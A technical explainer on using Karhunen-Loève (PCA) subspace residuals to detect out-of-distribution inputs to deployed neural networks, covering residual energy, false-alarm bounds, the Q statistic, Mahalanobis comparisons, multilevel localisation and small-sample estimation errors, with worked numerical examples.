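# Karhunen-Loève subspace residuals as out-of-distribution detectors for deployed neural networks

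## How the residual test works

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data used to train a machine-learning model. A neural network returns an answer for every input, even one that resembles none of its training examples. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a picture of a crab "clapping" with high confidence, although its training data contains nothing related to crabs. In medicine or autonomous driving, such an error can do harm before anyone notices it. Engineers therefore add a monitor, a separate and usually much simpler program that examines each input and flags those on which the network is likely to fail.

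Confident errors come partly from the network's arithmetic. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into regions and applies a single linear formula in each. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) traces confident errors to the outermost regions, which extend without limit under the same formula because no training examples lie farther out to make the network change it. The paper illustrates this with small networks fitted to the curve y = x² between −3 and 3. A straight line that continues from x = 3 with the curve's slope reaches 51 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. In a classifier, the class scores grow this way, and the final step turns a wide gap between them into a probability close to 1.

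A monitor uses nominal data, samples that represent the conditions under which the system should operate, to describe what normal inputs look like. An input from a different distribution is out-of-distribution, or novel. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), give the general form of a detector, in which a function assigns each input a score and the detector rejects the input when the score reaches a threshold. The residual test finds the few directions in which nominal data vary most and scores a new input by how much of it lies outside them.

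### The Karhunen-Loève expansion

Let v be a random nominal input, written as a list of p numbers such as pixel values or sensor readings, with mean μ = E[v]. Its covariance matrix C is a p-by-p table. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of the i-th and j-th numbers' deviations from their means. The diagonal entries are the variances, and the other entries measure how each pair of numbers varies together.

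An eigenvector of C is a direction φ that the matrix scales without turning, so that Cφ = λφ, where the scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalue is the variance of the data along that direction, as Murphy, Gu and colleagues (2025) explain in *FINDER*. There are p such directions, all perpendicular to one another. By convention, they have unit length and are numbered from the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, to the smallest, λ_p.

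The Karhunen-Loève (KL) expansion rewrites the input in these directions:

v = E[v] + Σ √λ_k Y_k φ_k, with k running from 1 to p.

Each Y_k is a random number with mean zero and variance one, obtained by projecting v − μ onto φ_k and dividing by √λ_k. The Y_k are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, so an extreme value of Y₁ may still make an extreme value of Y₂ more likely. They would be independent if the data were Gaussian, but real data rarely are. Castrillón-Candás, Rosenbaum and Kon (2022) observe in *Distribution-Free Stochastic Analysis and Robust Multilevel Vector Field Anomaly Detection* that learning the joint distribution of the Y_k would take massive amounts of data. Their anomaly test doesn't require this distribution, only the eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

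Now keep the first M terms and drop the rest. The dropped part is the sum of √λ_k Y_k φ_k over k > M. Because the directions are perpendicular, its squared length is the sum of λ_k Y_k², and because each Y_k² averages to one, the mean squared error is

λ_{M+1} + λ_{M+2} + … + λ_p,

the sum of the tail eigenvalues. No other choice of M directions does better, a result that Castrillón-Candás, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *deFOREST*, state for finite vectors. The reason is short. The total variance is fixed, so the smallest error belongs to the subspace that captures the most variance. An M-dimensional subspace captures some fraction of each λ_k, between 0 and 1, and these fractions add up to M. The best use of that budget is to take the M largest eigenvalues whole.

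How much variance a few directions capture depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. Castrillón-Candás and Kon (2020), in *Change Detection*, work through the example of Brownian motion, the path of a continuous random walk, over one unit of time. Its k-th eigenvalue is 4/((2k − 1)²π²) and its total variance is 1/2, so the first direction accounts for 81% of the variance and the first two account for 90%.

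The KL expansion was built for objects like random paths, which are functions with infinitely many values. For vectors of finite length, it reduces to principal component analysis (PCA), the standard statistical method for finding the directions of greatest variance, and the KL eigenvectors are the principal components. Castrillón-Candás, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Tensor Space Feature Theory with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, call the two "practically the same" in this setting. People usually use PCA to compress data, keeping only the leading components. The residual test instead keeps the remaining components, where nominal data vary little and a modest deviation stands out.

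The optimality theorem concerns only the reconstruction of nominal data. No calculation on that data can determine whether novel inputs leave the retained subspace, because that depends on the novel inputs themselves.

### The detector

Murphy and colleagues trace the plain form of the test to work by Lakhina and colleagues in 2004, which used PCA residuals to find anomalies in network traffic. It has hardly changed since:

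1. Collect N nominal samples that cover the conditions of normal operation.
2. Compute their mean μ and subtract it from every sample.
3. Estimate the covariance by averaging the products of the centred values. The result is the sample covariance.
4. Compute its eigenvectors and keep the M with the largest eigenvalues. Their span is the principal subspace, and the matrix P projects onto it.
5. For a new input x, compute the residual energy r(x) = ‖(I − P)(x − μ)‖², where I is the identity matrix. This is the squared length of the part of the centred input that lies outside the principal subspace.
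6. Flag x as novel if r(x) exceeds a threshold τ.

Steps 1 to 4 happen once, before deployment. For each input, the monitor then computes r(x) as the squared length of x − μ minus the sum of its M squared projections. This takes only M + 1 sums of p products and doesn't require the full matrix I − P.

The designer has to choose M and τ. A small M leaves a lot of ordinary variation in the residual, which hides small anomalies. A large M increases the number of directions in which novel inputs can vary without being detected, and at M = p the residual is zero for every input. If the covariance is known, it gives a bound on how often the residuals of nominal inputs can exceed τ. But a subspace estimated from few samples is tilted away from the true one, which lets nominal variation into the residual.

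### An example in three dimensions

Take inputs of three numbers with mean μ = (5, 5, 5) and covariance matrix

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1st** | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| **2nd** | 2 | 4.25 | 4 |
| **3rd** | 2 | 4 | 4.25 |

The eigenvalues are 9.25, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first eigenvector is φ₁ = (1, 2, 2)/3. Nominal inputs therefore lie close to a line through the mean. When the first number rises by one, the other two tend to rise by two each. With M = 1, the principal subspace is that line. It accounts for 95% of the total variance of 9.75, and the expected residual energy of a nominal input is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The threshold in this example is τ = 2.

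| Input x | x − μ | Distance from the mean | Projection on φ₁ | Residual energy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal: (6.4, 6.6, 7.2) | (1.4, 1.6, 2.2) | 3.06 | 3 | 0.36 | accepted |
| Novel, off the line: (5, 7, 3) | (0, 2, −2) | 2.83 | 0 | 8 | flagged |
| Novel, far along the line: (15, 25, 25) | (10, 20, 20) | 30 | 30 | 0 | accepted in error |

For the nominal input, the projection on φ₁ is (1.4 + 2 × 1.6 + 2 × 2.2)/3 = 3. The squared length of x − μ is 9.36, and subtracting 3² leaves a squared residual of 0.36.

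The test is good at catching inputs like the second one, whose numbers are unusual only in combination. Each of the three numbers lies within one standard deviation of its own mean, so checking them separately would not flag the input. It is even closer to the mean than the nominal input. But the second and third numbers normally move together, and here they move in opposite directions, which gives a residual energy of 8, sixteen times the nominal average.

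The third input lies almost ten standard deviations from the mean along φ₁, but its residual energy is exactly zero, so it counts as more normal under the test than the nominal input does. Any threshold τ low enough to flag it would flag every input.

Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove the general case in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. Any centred input that is a combination of the retained eigenvectors equals its own projection, so its residual is zero however large the coefficients are. Such an input can therefore lie arbitrarily far from every nominal sample. The proof extends to linear autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and then reconstruct their input, because a fully trained one recovers the same subspace. A score that also measures position inside the subspace would catch the third input. The usual candidate is the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the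 deviation in each direction by the nominal spread there. How much the blind spot matters in practice depends on what the leading directions represent. If nominal photographs varied mainly in overall brightness, a badly overexposed frame could pass.

### Raw inputs and feature vectors

In the simplest case, the p numbers in the six steps are the measurements themselves. Castrillón-Candás and colleagues do this in *deFOREST*, a study of Amazon forest loss, where the numbers are values of a vegetation index computed from satellite images. In one demonstration they estimated the covariance from 71 images of 150 by 150 pixels, so p was 22,500 and N was 71. They tracked the residual pixel by pixel instead of summing it over the image. At a pixel in a logged area, the residual rose around day 3484 and was back at its nominal level by day 3704, after leaves from neighbouring trees had closed the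 gap.

For a deployed network, the more common choice is the feature vector, the list of numbers that one of its layers produces for an input. The engineer runs the nominal samples through the trained network, records the outputs of a late layer, and applies the steps to those outputs. This leaves the network unchanged, so it meets two of Valdenegro-Toro's requirements for a detector, that it be easy to add to a trained model and that it need no retraining.

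Wang and colleagues explain why it is better to test the features than the class scores. The last layer of a classifier multiplies the feature vector by a matrix to get one score per class. There are usually fewer classes than features, so changes in some directions of feature space have no effect on the scores. They cite earlier work that used this to alter images so drastically that they resembled no training image, while the classifier remained confident. A residual computed on the features can detect changes in those directions. They use the length of the residual instead of its square, which ranks inputs identically. They also measure deviations from a point derived from the last layer's weights instead of from the mean, which can change the ranking.

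The residual test fails differently on raw inputs than on features. A test on raw inputs is independent of the network, so it can flag a change in lighting that would not have affected the network's answer. A test on features cannot detect differences that the network has discarded, because a novel object and a familiar one with the same feature vector also have the same residual.

### Measuring a detector

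At a fixed threshold τ, a detector's false-alarm rate is the share of nominal inputs it flags, and its detection rate is the share of novel inputs it flags. Raising τ lowers both rates.

When researchers want a measure that does not depend on τ, they usually use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random nominal one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss some novel inputs badly. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested it on pictures of clothing, using the uncertainty of its predictions as the score. The AUROC was 97%, but the network's uncertainty was very low for some of the clothing. The third input above suggests how a residual score could fail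 in a similar way. If 90% of novel inputs have larger residuals than any nominal input and the other 10% lie exactly in the principal subspace, the AUROC is 90%, but no useful threshold can detect the inputs in the subspace.

The other common figure is FPR95, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". The name is easy to misread because "positive" here means nominal, a convention that *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) sets out explicitly. With the threshold set so that the detector accepts 95% of nominal inputs, FPR95 is the share of novel inputs it also accepts, which is its miss rate. An FPR95 of 30% therefore means a detection rate of 70%, while the false-alarm rate is 5% by construction for every detector. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines the measure correctly but then describes it as an indication of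 the "propensity for false alarms". Some papers use the opposite convention, in which the detector must catch 95% of novel inputs and FPR95 is the share of nominal inputs it flags. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two conventions without saying so, which makes some published comparisons hard to interpret.

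In a running system, the fixed 5% of in-distribution inputs that are wrongly flagged can matter more than the FPR95 itself. If a monitor with an FPR95 of 10% receives 10,000 inputs a day, 10 of them novel, it catches about 9 of the 10 and raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real. AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how rare novel inputs are.

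## What the theory guarantees when the covariance is known

If the mean μ and covariance matrix C are known exactly, the principal subspace has no estimation error. A designer can then bound how often nominal inputs exceed the threshold, even without knowing the data distribution. Determining how often novel inputs exceed it requires further assumptions.

### A bound on false alarms for any distribution

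Take a direction ψ of unit length, perpendicular to the M retained eigenvectors, and let d be the projection of a nominal input's deviation v − μ onto ψ. The first M terms of the KL expansion contribute nothing to d, which leaves

d = Σ √λ_k Y_k ⟨φ_k, ψ⟩, with k running from M + 1 to p.

The overlap ⟨φ_k, ψ⟩ is the inner product of the two directions. Each Y_k averages to zero, so d does too. Because the Y_k are uncorrelated and have variance one, the variance of d is

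Var(d) = Σ λ_k ⟨φ_k, ψ⟩², again over k > M.

Castrillón-Candás and Kon derive this formula and then note that no squared overlap can exceed one, so the variance is at most the tail sum, λ_{M+1} + … + λ_p.

Chebyshev's inequality turns a variance into a probability. Whatever its distribution, a random number lies c or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/c². In their 2021 paper on machine-learning features, Castrillón-Candás and colleagues use it to test the hypothesis that an input is nominal. For a chosen false-alarm rate α,

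P( |d| ≥ √(tail sum / α) ) ≤ α.

This holds for skewed, heavy-tailed or otherwise awkward data, as long as the variances are finite.

The bound is looser than necessary. Because ψ has unit length and lies in the span of the tail eigenvectors, its squared overlaps with them add up to one. The variance of d is therefore a weighted average of the tail eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, λ_{M+1}. Replacing the tail sum with λ_{M+1} gives a lower threshold with the same guarantee.

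How much the sharper threshold helps depends on how quickly the tail eigenvalues fall. Suppose p = 1,000, M = 10, all 990 tail eigenvalues equal 1, and the allowed false-alarm rate is 1%. The published threshold is √(990/0.01), or about 315, for a coefficient whose standard deviation is 1. The sharper threshold is √(1/0.01) = 10. If the data were Gaussian, 2.58 would be enough. For the Brownian motion described earlier, whose eigenvalues fall quickly, the difference is small. With M = 2, the published threshold is 2.2 and the sharper one is 1.3.

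The published threshold does have the advantage of covering every direction at once. A monitor that checks 990 perpendicular coefficients against the threshold of 10 could raise a false alarm on far more than 1% of nominal inputs, since each coefficient has its own chance of exceeding it. But no squared coefficient can be larger than the total residual energy, whose mean is the tail sum, so the probability that any of the 990 exceeds 315 is still at most 1%. For independent Gaussian coefficients, a threshold of about 4.4 would be enough to keep that probability near 1%.

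The 2022 paper on vector fields by Castrillón-Candás and colleagues misprints the coefficient bound, omitting the square root on the tail sum. Copying the misprint raises the threshold in the example above from 315 to 9,900, which makes the test useless. If the tail sum is 0.01, it lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.1, and the guarantee no longer holds. *deFOREST*, also by Castrillón-Candás and colleagues, avoids both the misprint and the loose variance. Its threshold for pixel i uses the exact variance of the residual there, Σ λ_k φ_k[i]² over k > M, where φ_k[i] is the i-th entry of φ_k.

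### A bound on the total residual energy

The detector described earlier flags an input by its total residual energy r(x), not by one coefficient. Murphy and colleagues bound this kind of score with Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity reaches c times its mean with probability at most 1/c. Their Lemma 2.3 applies to the energy of a centred input in any finite-dimensional subspace S with perpendicular unit directions s₁, s₂, and so on:

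P( energy in S ≥ ε² ) ≤ (1/ε²) Σ_m Σ_k λ_k ⟨φ_k, s_m⟩².

The double sum is the mean energy of nominal data in S. If S contains everything outside the principal subspace, the double sum equals the tail sum, and a false-alarm rate of α requires the threshold τ = tail sum / α.

| Quantity tested | Assumption | Threshold for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One coefficient | none, published variance bound | 315 |
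| One coefficient | none, variance at most λ_{M+1} | 10 |
| One coefficient | Gaussian data | 2.58 |
| Total residual energy | none, Markov | 99,000 |
| Total residual energy | Gaussian data | 1,096 |

*All rows use 990 tail eigenvalues equal to 1.*

The Gaussian threshold for the total energy comes from the chi-square distribution, which describes a sum of squared independent Gaussian variables. This threshold is 11% above the mean of 990, because fluctuations in 990 independent terms largely cancel. Markov's threshold is a hundred times the mean. Murphy and colleagues concede that their inequality is "rarely a tight bound" and that knowing more about the Y_k would give more useful bounds.

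Without such knowledge, Markov's threshold cannot be lowered. If nominal inputs have zero residual energy 99% of the time and a residual energy of 99,000 otherwise, their mean energy is 990 and they reach the threshold exactly 1% of the time. Few real systems behave like this, but a milder form is plausible. If some nominal images have much higher contrast than others, all their residual coefficients grow together. The coefficients can still be uncorrelated, but variations in their squares no longer cancel when summed.

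A designer who also knows the variance of the residual energy can set a much tighter threshold without assuming a full distribution. For independent Gaussian coefficients, this variance is 2 × 990 = 1,980. Any distribution with that mean and variance satisfies the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which puts the 1% threshold at about 1,433. However, the variance depends on fourth powers of the data, which are sensitive to rare extreme values.

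### The Q statistic

Engineers who monitor factories have used the Gaussian version for decades. They call the residual energy the Q statistic, or the squared prediction error. Jackson and Mudholkar proposed a test for it in 1979 that assumes the covariance matrix is known, an assumption they considered reasonable for many quality-control applications.

For unequal tail eigenvalues, the residual energy of Gaussian data is a weighted sum of chi-square variables and has no simple formula for its percentiles. Jackson and Mudholkar's approximation relies on the fact that a suitable power of the energy, r^h₀, is close to normally distributed. Let θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ be the sums of the tail eigenvalues, their squares and their cubes, and let z be the normal percentile, 2.33 for a 1% false-alarm rate. The threshold is then

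Q_α = θ₁ [ 1 − θ₂h₀(1 − h₀)/θ₁² + z h₀ √(2θ₂)/θ₁ ]^(1/h₀), with h₀ = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²).

For 990 eigenvalues of 1, h₀ is 1/3 and the formula reproduces the threshold of 1,096.

When the tail is less even, h₀ can be negative, and the threshold formula must keep its sign. Suppose ten tail eigenvalues are 50 and the other 980 are 0.5, which again add up to 990. Then h₀ is about −0.29, and the threshold is about 1,690. *Towards federated multivariate statistical process control (FedMSPC)* (2022) writes the last term with h₀² under the square root, which drops the minus sign of h₀. Taken literally, that version gives a threshold of about 589, well below the mean, and would flag more than 99% of nominal inputs.

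*Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) instead recommends an older approximation by Box, which fits a scaled chi-square distribution with the same mean and variance. For this uneven tail, Box's threshold is about 1,587, while the true 99th percentile is about 1,652. Box's method would produce about 1.6% false alarms, and Jackson and Mudholkar's about 0.8%. Non-Gaussian data could cause a much larger error than either approximation.

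In a chemical-plant simulation, *OperAItor* (2026) hedges against this risk by setting its monitor's threshold to the larger of the theoretical 99th percentile and the 99th percentile observed in the 3,040 nominal samples of 42 features used to fit the monitor. The monitor confirms a fault only after three consecutive samples exceed a threshold. This removes many isolated false alarms, although samples taken half a minute apart are unlikely to be independent.

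### Why the bound does not guarantee detection

Chebyshev's and Markov's inequalities bound how often nominal inputs raise an alarm. They don't guarantee that novel inputs will raise one, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy both bounds. Detection depends on how much of the novel input lies outside the principal subspace, which the designer has to assume or measure.

Castrillón-Candás and Kon make the assumption explicit. They write a novel input as a nominal one plus a new part w that is perpendicular to the subspace. If w is uncorrelated with the nominal variation, the mean residual energy is the mean energy of w plus the tail sum. They also give bounds for the correlated case, but these are incorrect as printed. If w cancels the nominal tail exactly, the residual is zero, yet their lower bound is positive whenever the tail sum is below one.

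The 2021 paper goes further, stating in its discussion that for signals in a finite-dimensional eigenspace, and with enough data, the approach "leads to perfect classification", and citing the Chebyshev test as the reason. The part of this claim about false alarms is correct. If nominal data lie entirely in the M retained directions, the tail sum is zero, so every nominal residual is zero and the monitor can flag any positive residual without false alarms.

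The detection half requires every novel input to leave the nominal subspace, which the theorem does not assume. If nominal inputs are ±1 times φ₁ and novel ones are ±10 times φ₁, their lengths separate them perfectly, but both lie in the blind spot described earlier, however much data is available. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that classification becomes "nearly impossible" when the two classes have very similar eigenvalues and eigenvectors, but the residual test can fail even when the eigenvalues differ by a factor of 100, as they do in this example.

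Chance alone would rarely produce such an input. On average, a fraction M/p of a random deviation's energy lies in the subspace, which is 1% for M = 10 and p = 1,000. The danger comes from novel inputs that vary in the same ways as nominal ones but by larger amounts, and from attackers. Bouman and Heskes point out that an attacker can search for inputs that the detector reconstructs well. Switching to a non-linear autoencoder does not necessarily help. In their simplest example, nominal points lie on the diagonal of a plane, and a small ReLU network trained to reconstruct them also reconstructs points arbitrarily far out along it.

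### How large a novel deviation must be

When the novel part leaves the subspace and the data are Gaussian, the detection rate can be calculated exactly. Let each of the 990 residual dimensions have variance σ², and let a novel input be a nominal one plus a fixed deviation whose part outside the subspace has energy E. Then r/σ² follows a non-central chi-square distribution with mean 990 + E/σ² and variance 2(990 + 2E/σ²).

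A false-alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold at about 1,064σ². To detect 95% of novel inputs, the deviation must be large enough that only 5% of their distribution falls below the threshold. This happens at E ≈ 157σ², where the mean is 1,147σ² and the standard deviation is about 51σ².

If the designer knew the direction of the deviation in advance, the test would need only one coefficient. With a threshold of 1.645σ, it would detect a shift of 3.29σ (an energy of about 11σ²) 95% of the time. When the direction is unknown, the deviation needs about 14 times as much energy to be detected at the same rate, because the test must add up the noise in all 990 residual dimensions to be sure of including the signal. The required energy grows roughly as the square root of the number of residual dimensions.

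Spread evenly across all 990 dimensions, the same 157σ² shifts each one by only 0.4σ, too little to detect by checking them separately. Concentrated in one dimension, it is a shift of 12.5σ, far more than a separate check would need. Testing each of the 990 coefficients individually, with a threshold that keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, would detect a deviation along one of them at about 32σ². Residual energy is therefore a good choice for detecting diffuse anomalies but inefficient for concentrated ones.

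The distribution-free guarantee makes the detector much less sensitive. Markov's threshold for 5% false alarms is 19,800σ², and 95% detection then requires a novel energy of about 19,300σ², more than 120 times what the chi-square threshold requires. A designer who can measure false alarms on held-out nominal data has little reason to use Markov's threshold.

### Comparison with the Mahalanobis distance

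The Mahalanobis distance uses the same projections as the residual but weighs them differently. Let t_k be the projection of x − μ onto φ_k. Then

- residual energy: r(x) = Σ t_k² over k > M,
- squared Mahalanobis distance: D²(x) = Σ t_k²/λ_k over all k.

Process engineers call the part of D² inside the principal subspace Hotelling's T² statistic. If M = p, T² covers every component, so it equals D², as SAS's *Relationship of Principal Components to Multivariate Control Charts* shows.

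In the three-dimensional example above, D² is 2.4 for the nominal input, 32 for the novel input off the line and 97 for the one far along it. For three-dimensional Gaussian data, the 99th percentile of D² is 11.3, so a threshold at that value accepts the nominal input and flags both novel ones. D² flags the input far along the line because it includes the term t₁²/λ₁, which the residual leaves out.

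Outside the subspace, the difference lies in the division by λ_k. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) defines a partial Mahalanobis distance, which sums t_k²/λ_k over a chosen range of components. Over the components after M, it is the residual energy with each term divided by its tail eigenvalue. If the tail eigenvalues are all equal, the two scores rank inputs identically. Otherwise each is sensitive to anomalies that the other misses, as the uneven tail of ten eigenvalues of 50 and 980 of 0.5 shows:

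| Deviation outside the subspace | Rise in residual energy | Rise in weighted residual |
|---|---|---|
| Energy 100, along a direction with variance 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Energy 1,000, along a direction with variance 50 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

*Each rise is in standard deviations of the score on nominal Gaussian data.*

The deviation of energy 100 is 14 standard deviations long in its own direction, but in the plain residual the fluctuations of the ten noisy directions hide it. The deviation of energy 1,000 is large in absolute terms but only 4.5 standard deviations long. The weighted residual scales every direction to the same variance, so the combined noise of the 980 quiet directions hides this deviation.

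*SSD* (2021) treated features of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as nominal and those of CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, as novel. The directions with the largest eigenvalues separated the two sets worst, although they dominate an unweighted distance. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* likewise concludes that low-variance directions hold information critical for detecting anomalies but of little use for classification.

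*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports the opposite with CIFAR-100 as the nominal set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one. Novel inputs differed from nominal ones in the 120 directions with the largest eigenvalues but looked nominal in the rest, which contributed so much to the total distance that they hid the difference. A residual test with M = 120 would have discarded the directions that distinguished the two sets. The nominal covariance cannot be used to tell which case applies.

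The obvious compromise is to monitor both parts. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) considers T² and the residual statistic, Q, most effective together. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) interprets them physically, with T² tracking variation within known operating bounds and Q detecting events that break the usual correlations. A monitor that raises an alarm when either statistic exceeds its own 1% threshold can have a false-alarm rate of up to 2%, so the designer has to divide the total allowed false-alarm rate between the two.

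*Quantum Spectral Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes Q as the usual default when only one score is practical, because it directly tests whether an input leaves the subspace and does not require dividing by eigenvalues. That division is harmless when the eigenvalues are known, but when they are estimated, a direction whose variance is underestimated receives far too much weight.

### Locating an anomaly with a multilevel basis

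A single residual energy shows that something has changed but not where. The residual at each pixel or sensor locates the change only imperfectly, because the projection mixes all the positions. Suppose that in the three-dimensional example only the first number deviates, by 3, so that x − μ = (3, 0, 0). Subtracting the projection on φ₁ = (1, 2, 2)/3 leaves (2.67, −0.67, −0.67), so the two unchanged numbers also appear to deviate.

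Castrillón-Candás and Kon solve this with a multilevel basis, a set of p − M perpendicular unit vectors that span everything outside the principal subspace. Most of them are non-zero only in a small region. The construction works upwards from small regions to large ones:

1. Divide the positions into two cells at the median of the coordinate along which they are most spread out. Repeat within each cell until the cells are small.
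2. In each of the smallest cells, restrict the M eigenvectors to the positions in that cell.
3. Use a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, to find every combination of those positions that is perpendicular to all M restricted eigenvectors. These combinations become basis vectors for the cell.
4. Pass the remaining combinations up to the parent cell, merge them with those of the neighbouring cell, and repeat step 3.
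5. At the top, exactly M combinations remain, and they span the principal subspace.

Computation time is proportional to the number of positions times the number of levels. The basis vectors are perpendicular and span the whole residual space, so their squared coefficients add up to the residual energy. The method therefore divides this energy among cells without losing any.

In the three-dimensional example, suppose the first number is in one cell and the other two are in another. Step 3 yields no vector in the first cell and (0, 1, −1)/√2 in the second. Merging the cells produces (4, −1, −1)/(3√2). The novel input off the line deviates by (0, 2, −2), and all 8 units of its residual energy fall on (0, 1, −1)/√2, which places the anomaly in the second and third numbers. The deviation (3, 0, 0) also has a residual energy of 8, but its coefficient in the second cell is zero because changes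 outside a cell don't affect the coefficient of a vector that is zero outside that cell.

On a sphere sampled at 10,242 points, Castrillón-Candás and Kon added a small bump to a random field with 56 retained directions. The coefficients above 0.0001 marked the bump's position. This low threshold works only because the nominal field in this example lies exactly in the retained subspace and so leaves no residual.

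For fields that do leave a residual, the 2022 paper applies Markov's inequality to each cell. The cell's mean nominal energy divided by its observed energy is an upper bound on the probability that a nominal input would have at least that much energy there. For a cell with 20 times its mean nominal energy, the bound is 0.05. The paper describes this number as the probability that the input is nominal, but that is a different quantity, which also depends on how common anomalies are.

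The same paper compares the cell tests with a Q threshold on synthetic images, using a covariance estimated from 100 of them and M = 85. Both methods had a target false alarm rate of 5%. The cell tests flagged none of 200 nominal images and detected every added bump until heights fell to the order of 0.0001, while the Q test began to miss bumps at heights around 0.01. The Q test flagged 6% of nominal images, close to its target even though the random coefficients were uniform instead of Gaussian.

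The method's advantage more likely comes from the smoothness of the nominal images than from the way it sets its thresholds, which Castrillón-Candás and colleagues credit. The smooth images left almost no energy in many small cells, so even a faint bump was many times the usual amount there. The advantage would be smaller on noisy images. Markov's inequality cannot itself explain it, since it gives a much higher threshold than Q for the same energy. The test also flagged an image if any cell was significant, and with up to 127 cells tested at 5% each, the theory no longer limits the false-alarm rate for the whole image. Dividing the 5% among the cells would restore the guarantee.

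The construction requires inputs with meaningful positions, such as pixels, sensors, or the early layers of many image networks, which keep the layout of the picture. The late feature vectors that most monitors use are usually lists in no meaningful order. A tree built on that order can still isolate a group of features, but the group need not correspond to any part of the input.

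## What changes when the subspace is estimated from few samples

The guarantees so far assume that the designer knows μ and C exactly. In practice, the designer estimates both from N nominal samples and often sets the threshold on the same samples. When N is small, the estimated subspace fits random variation in those samples, so their residuals are too small, while new nominal inputs have larger residuals than they would with the true subspace. A threshold set on the original samples is therefore too low. In one realistic-looking case worked out below, the false-alarm rate is about 95% instead of the intended 5%.

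### The rank limit

Subtracting the sample mean makes the N samples sum to zero, so they span at most N − 1 dimensions and the sample covariance has rank at most N − 1. Its remaining eigenvalues are zero, whatever the true variances in those directions. In the Amazon demonstration in *deFOREST*, 71 images of 22,500 pixels could give at most 70 eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues.

As M grows towards this limit, the subspace comes to contain the samples. When M reaches the rank of the sample covariance, every training residual is zero. The three-dimensional example shows this with two nominal samples, (6.4, 6.6, 7.2) and (4, 3, 4). They provide only one direction, along the line joining them, which lies within 8 degrees of the true φ₁. Both samples are on the line, so both residuals are zero. New nominal inputs, however, have a mean residual energy of about 1.0, twice the 0.5 that the exact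 subspace leaves. About a third of the excess comes from the tilt of the line, and the rest comes from the difference between the sample mean, (5.2, 4.8, 5.6), and the true mean.

The Mahalanobis distance reaches the rank limit sooner because it divides by every eigenvalue. Chamain, Dharmawansa and colleagues (2019), in *Eigenvalue Based Detection of a Signal in Colored Noise*, study a detector that also needs every sample eigenvalue to be positive, so they require at least as many noise samples as dimensions. They assume the mean is known, and a monitor that estimates it needs one more sample. The residual test can be computed even when N is far below p, but the result may be misleading.

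Having few samples does reduce the computation. The p-by-p sample covariance has the same nonzero eigenvalues as an N-by-N matrix of inner products between samples, so the engineer can decompose the smaller matrix instead. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applies PCA to gradients, which record how a network's output would respond to a change in each of its parameters, so p is the number of parameters. It makes the smaller matrix smaller still by replacing the individual samples with one mean gradient per class. Ten classes then give at most nine directions after centring. Averaging removes much of the noise in each mean, but the resulting subspace describes only the differences between classes, and all variation within a class goes into the residual.

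### How far the subspace can turn

Write Ĉ for the sample covariance and P̂ for the projection onto its M leading eigenvectors. The Davis-Kahan theorem bounds the distance between P̂ and the true projection P by the error in the covariance, divided by the gap between the last retained eigenvalue and the first discarded one. Reiss and Wahl (2016), in *Non-asymptotic upper bounds for the reconstruction error of PCA*, derive a variant from which it follows that

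‖P̂ − P‖ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / (λ_M − λ_{M+1}),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A given error in the covariance does little harm when the retained directions have much more variance than the others. When the gap is narrow, the same error can swap φ_M for φ_{M+1}.

Such a swap affects the residual test less than the bound suggests. Reiss and Wahl analyse the excess risk, which is the mean residual energy of new data under the estimated subspace minus the tail sum. This is the leakage, the nominal variation that the estimated subspace lets through into the residual. Replacing φ_M with φ_{M+1} adds only λ_M − λ_{M+1} to it. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the estimated subspace is arbitrary and the leakage is still zero. The swap does change which novel inputs the monitor can detect, since a deviation along φ_{M+1} now leaves no residual.

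The Davis-Kahan bound is only useful together with an estimate of the covariance error. Koltchinskii and Lounici supplied one, which Stojnic (2026), in *Precise sample covariance spectral norm error*, restates. The expected error along the worst direction is, up to constant factors,

λ₁ × max( √(r/N), r/N ), where r = (λ₁ + … + λ_p)/λ₁ to a close approximation.

The effective rank r is the sum of the variances along all principal directions divided by the largest, λ₁, so a thousand weak directions may together add less than one to r. The bound does not depend on the dimension p. If a few directions hold nearly all the variance, a few dozen samples can be enough to estimate the covariance with an error that is small relative to λ₁, even in a million dimensions.

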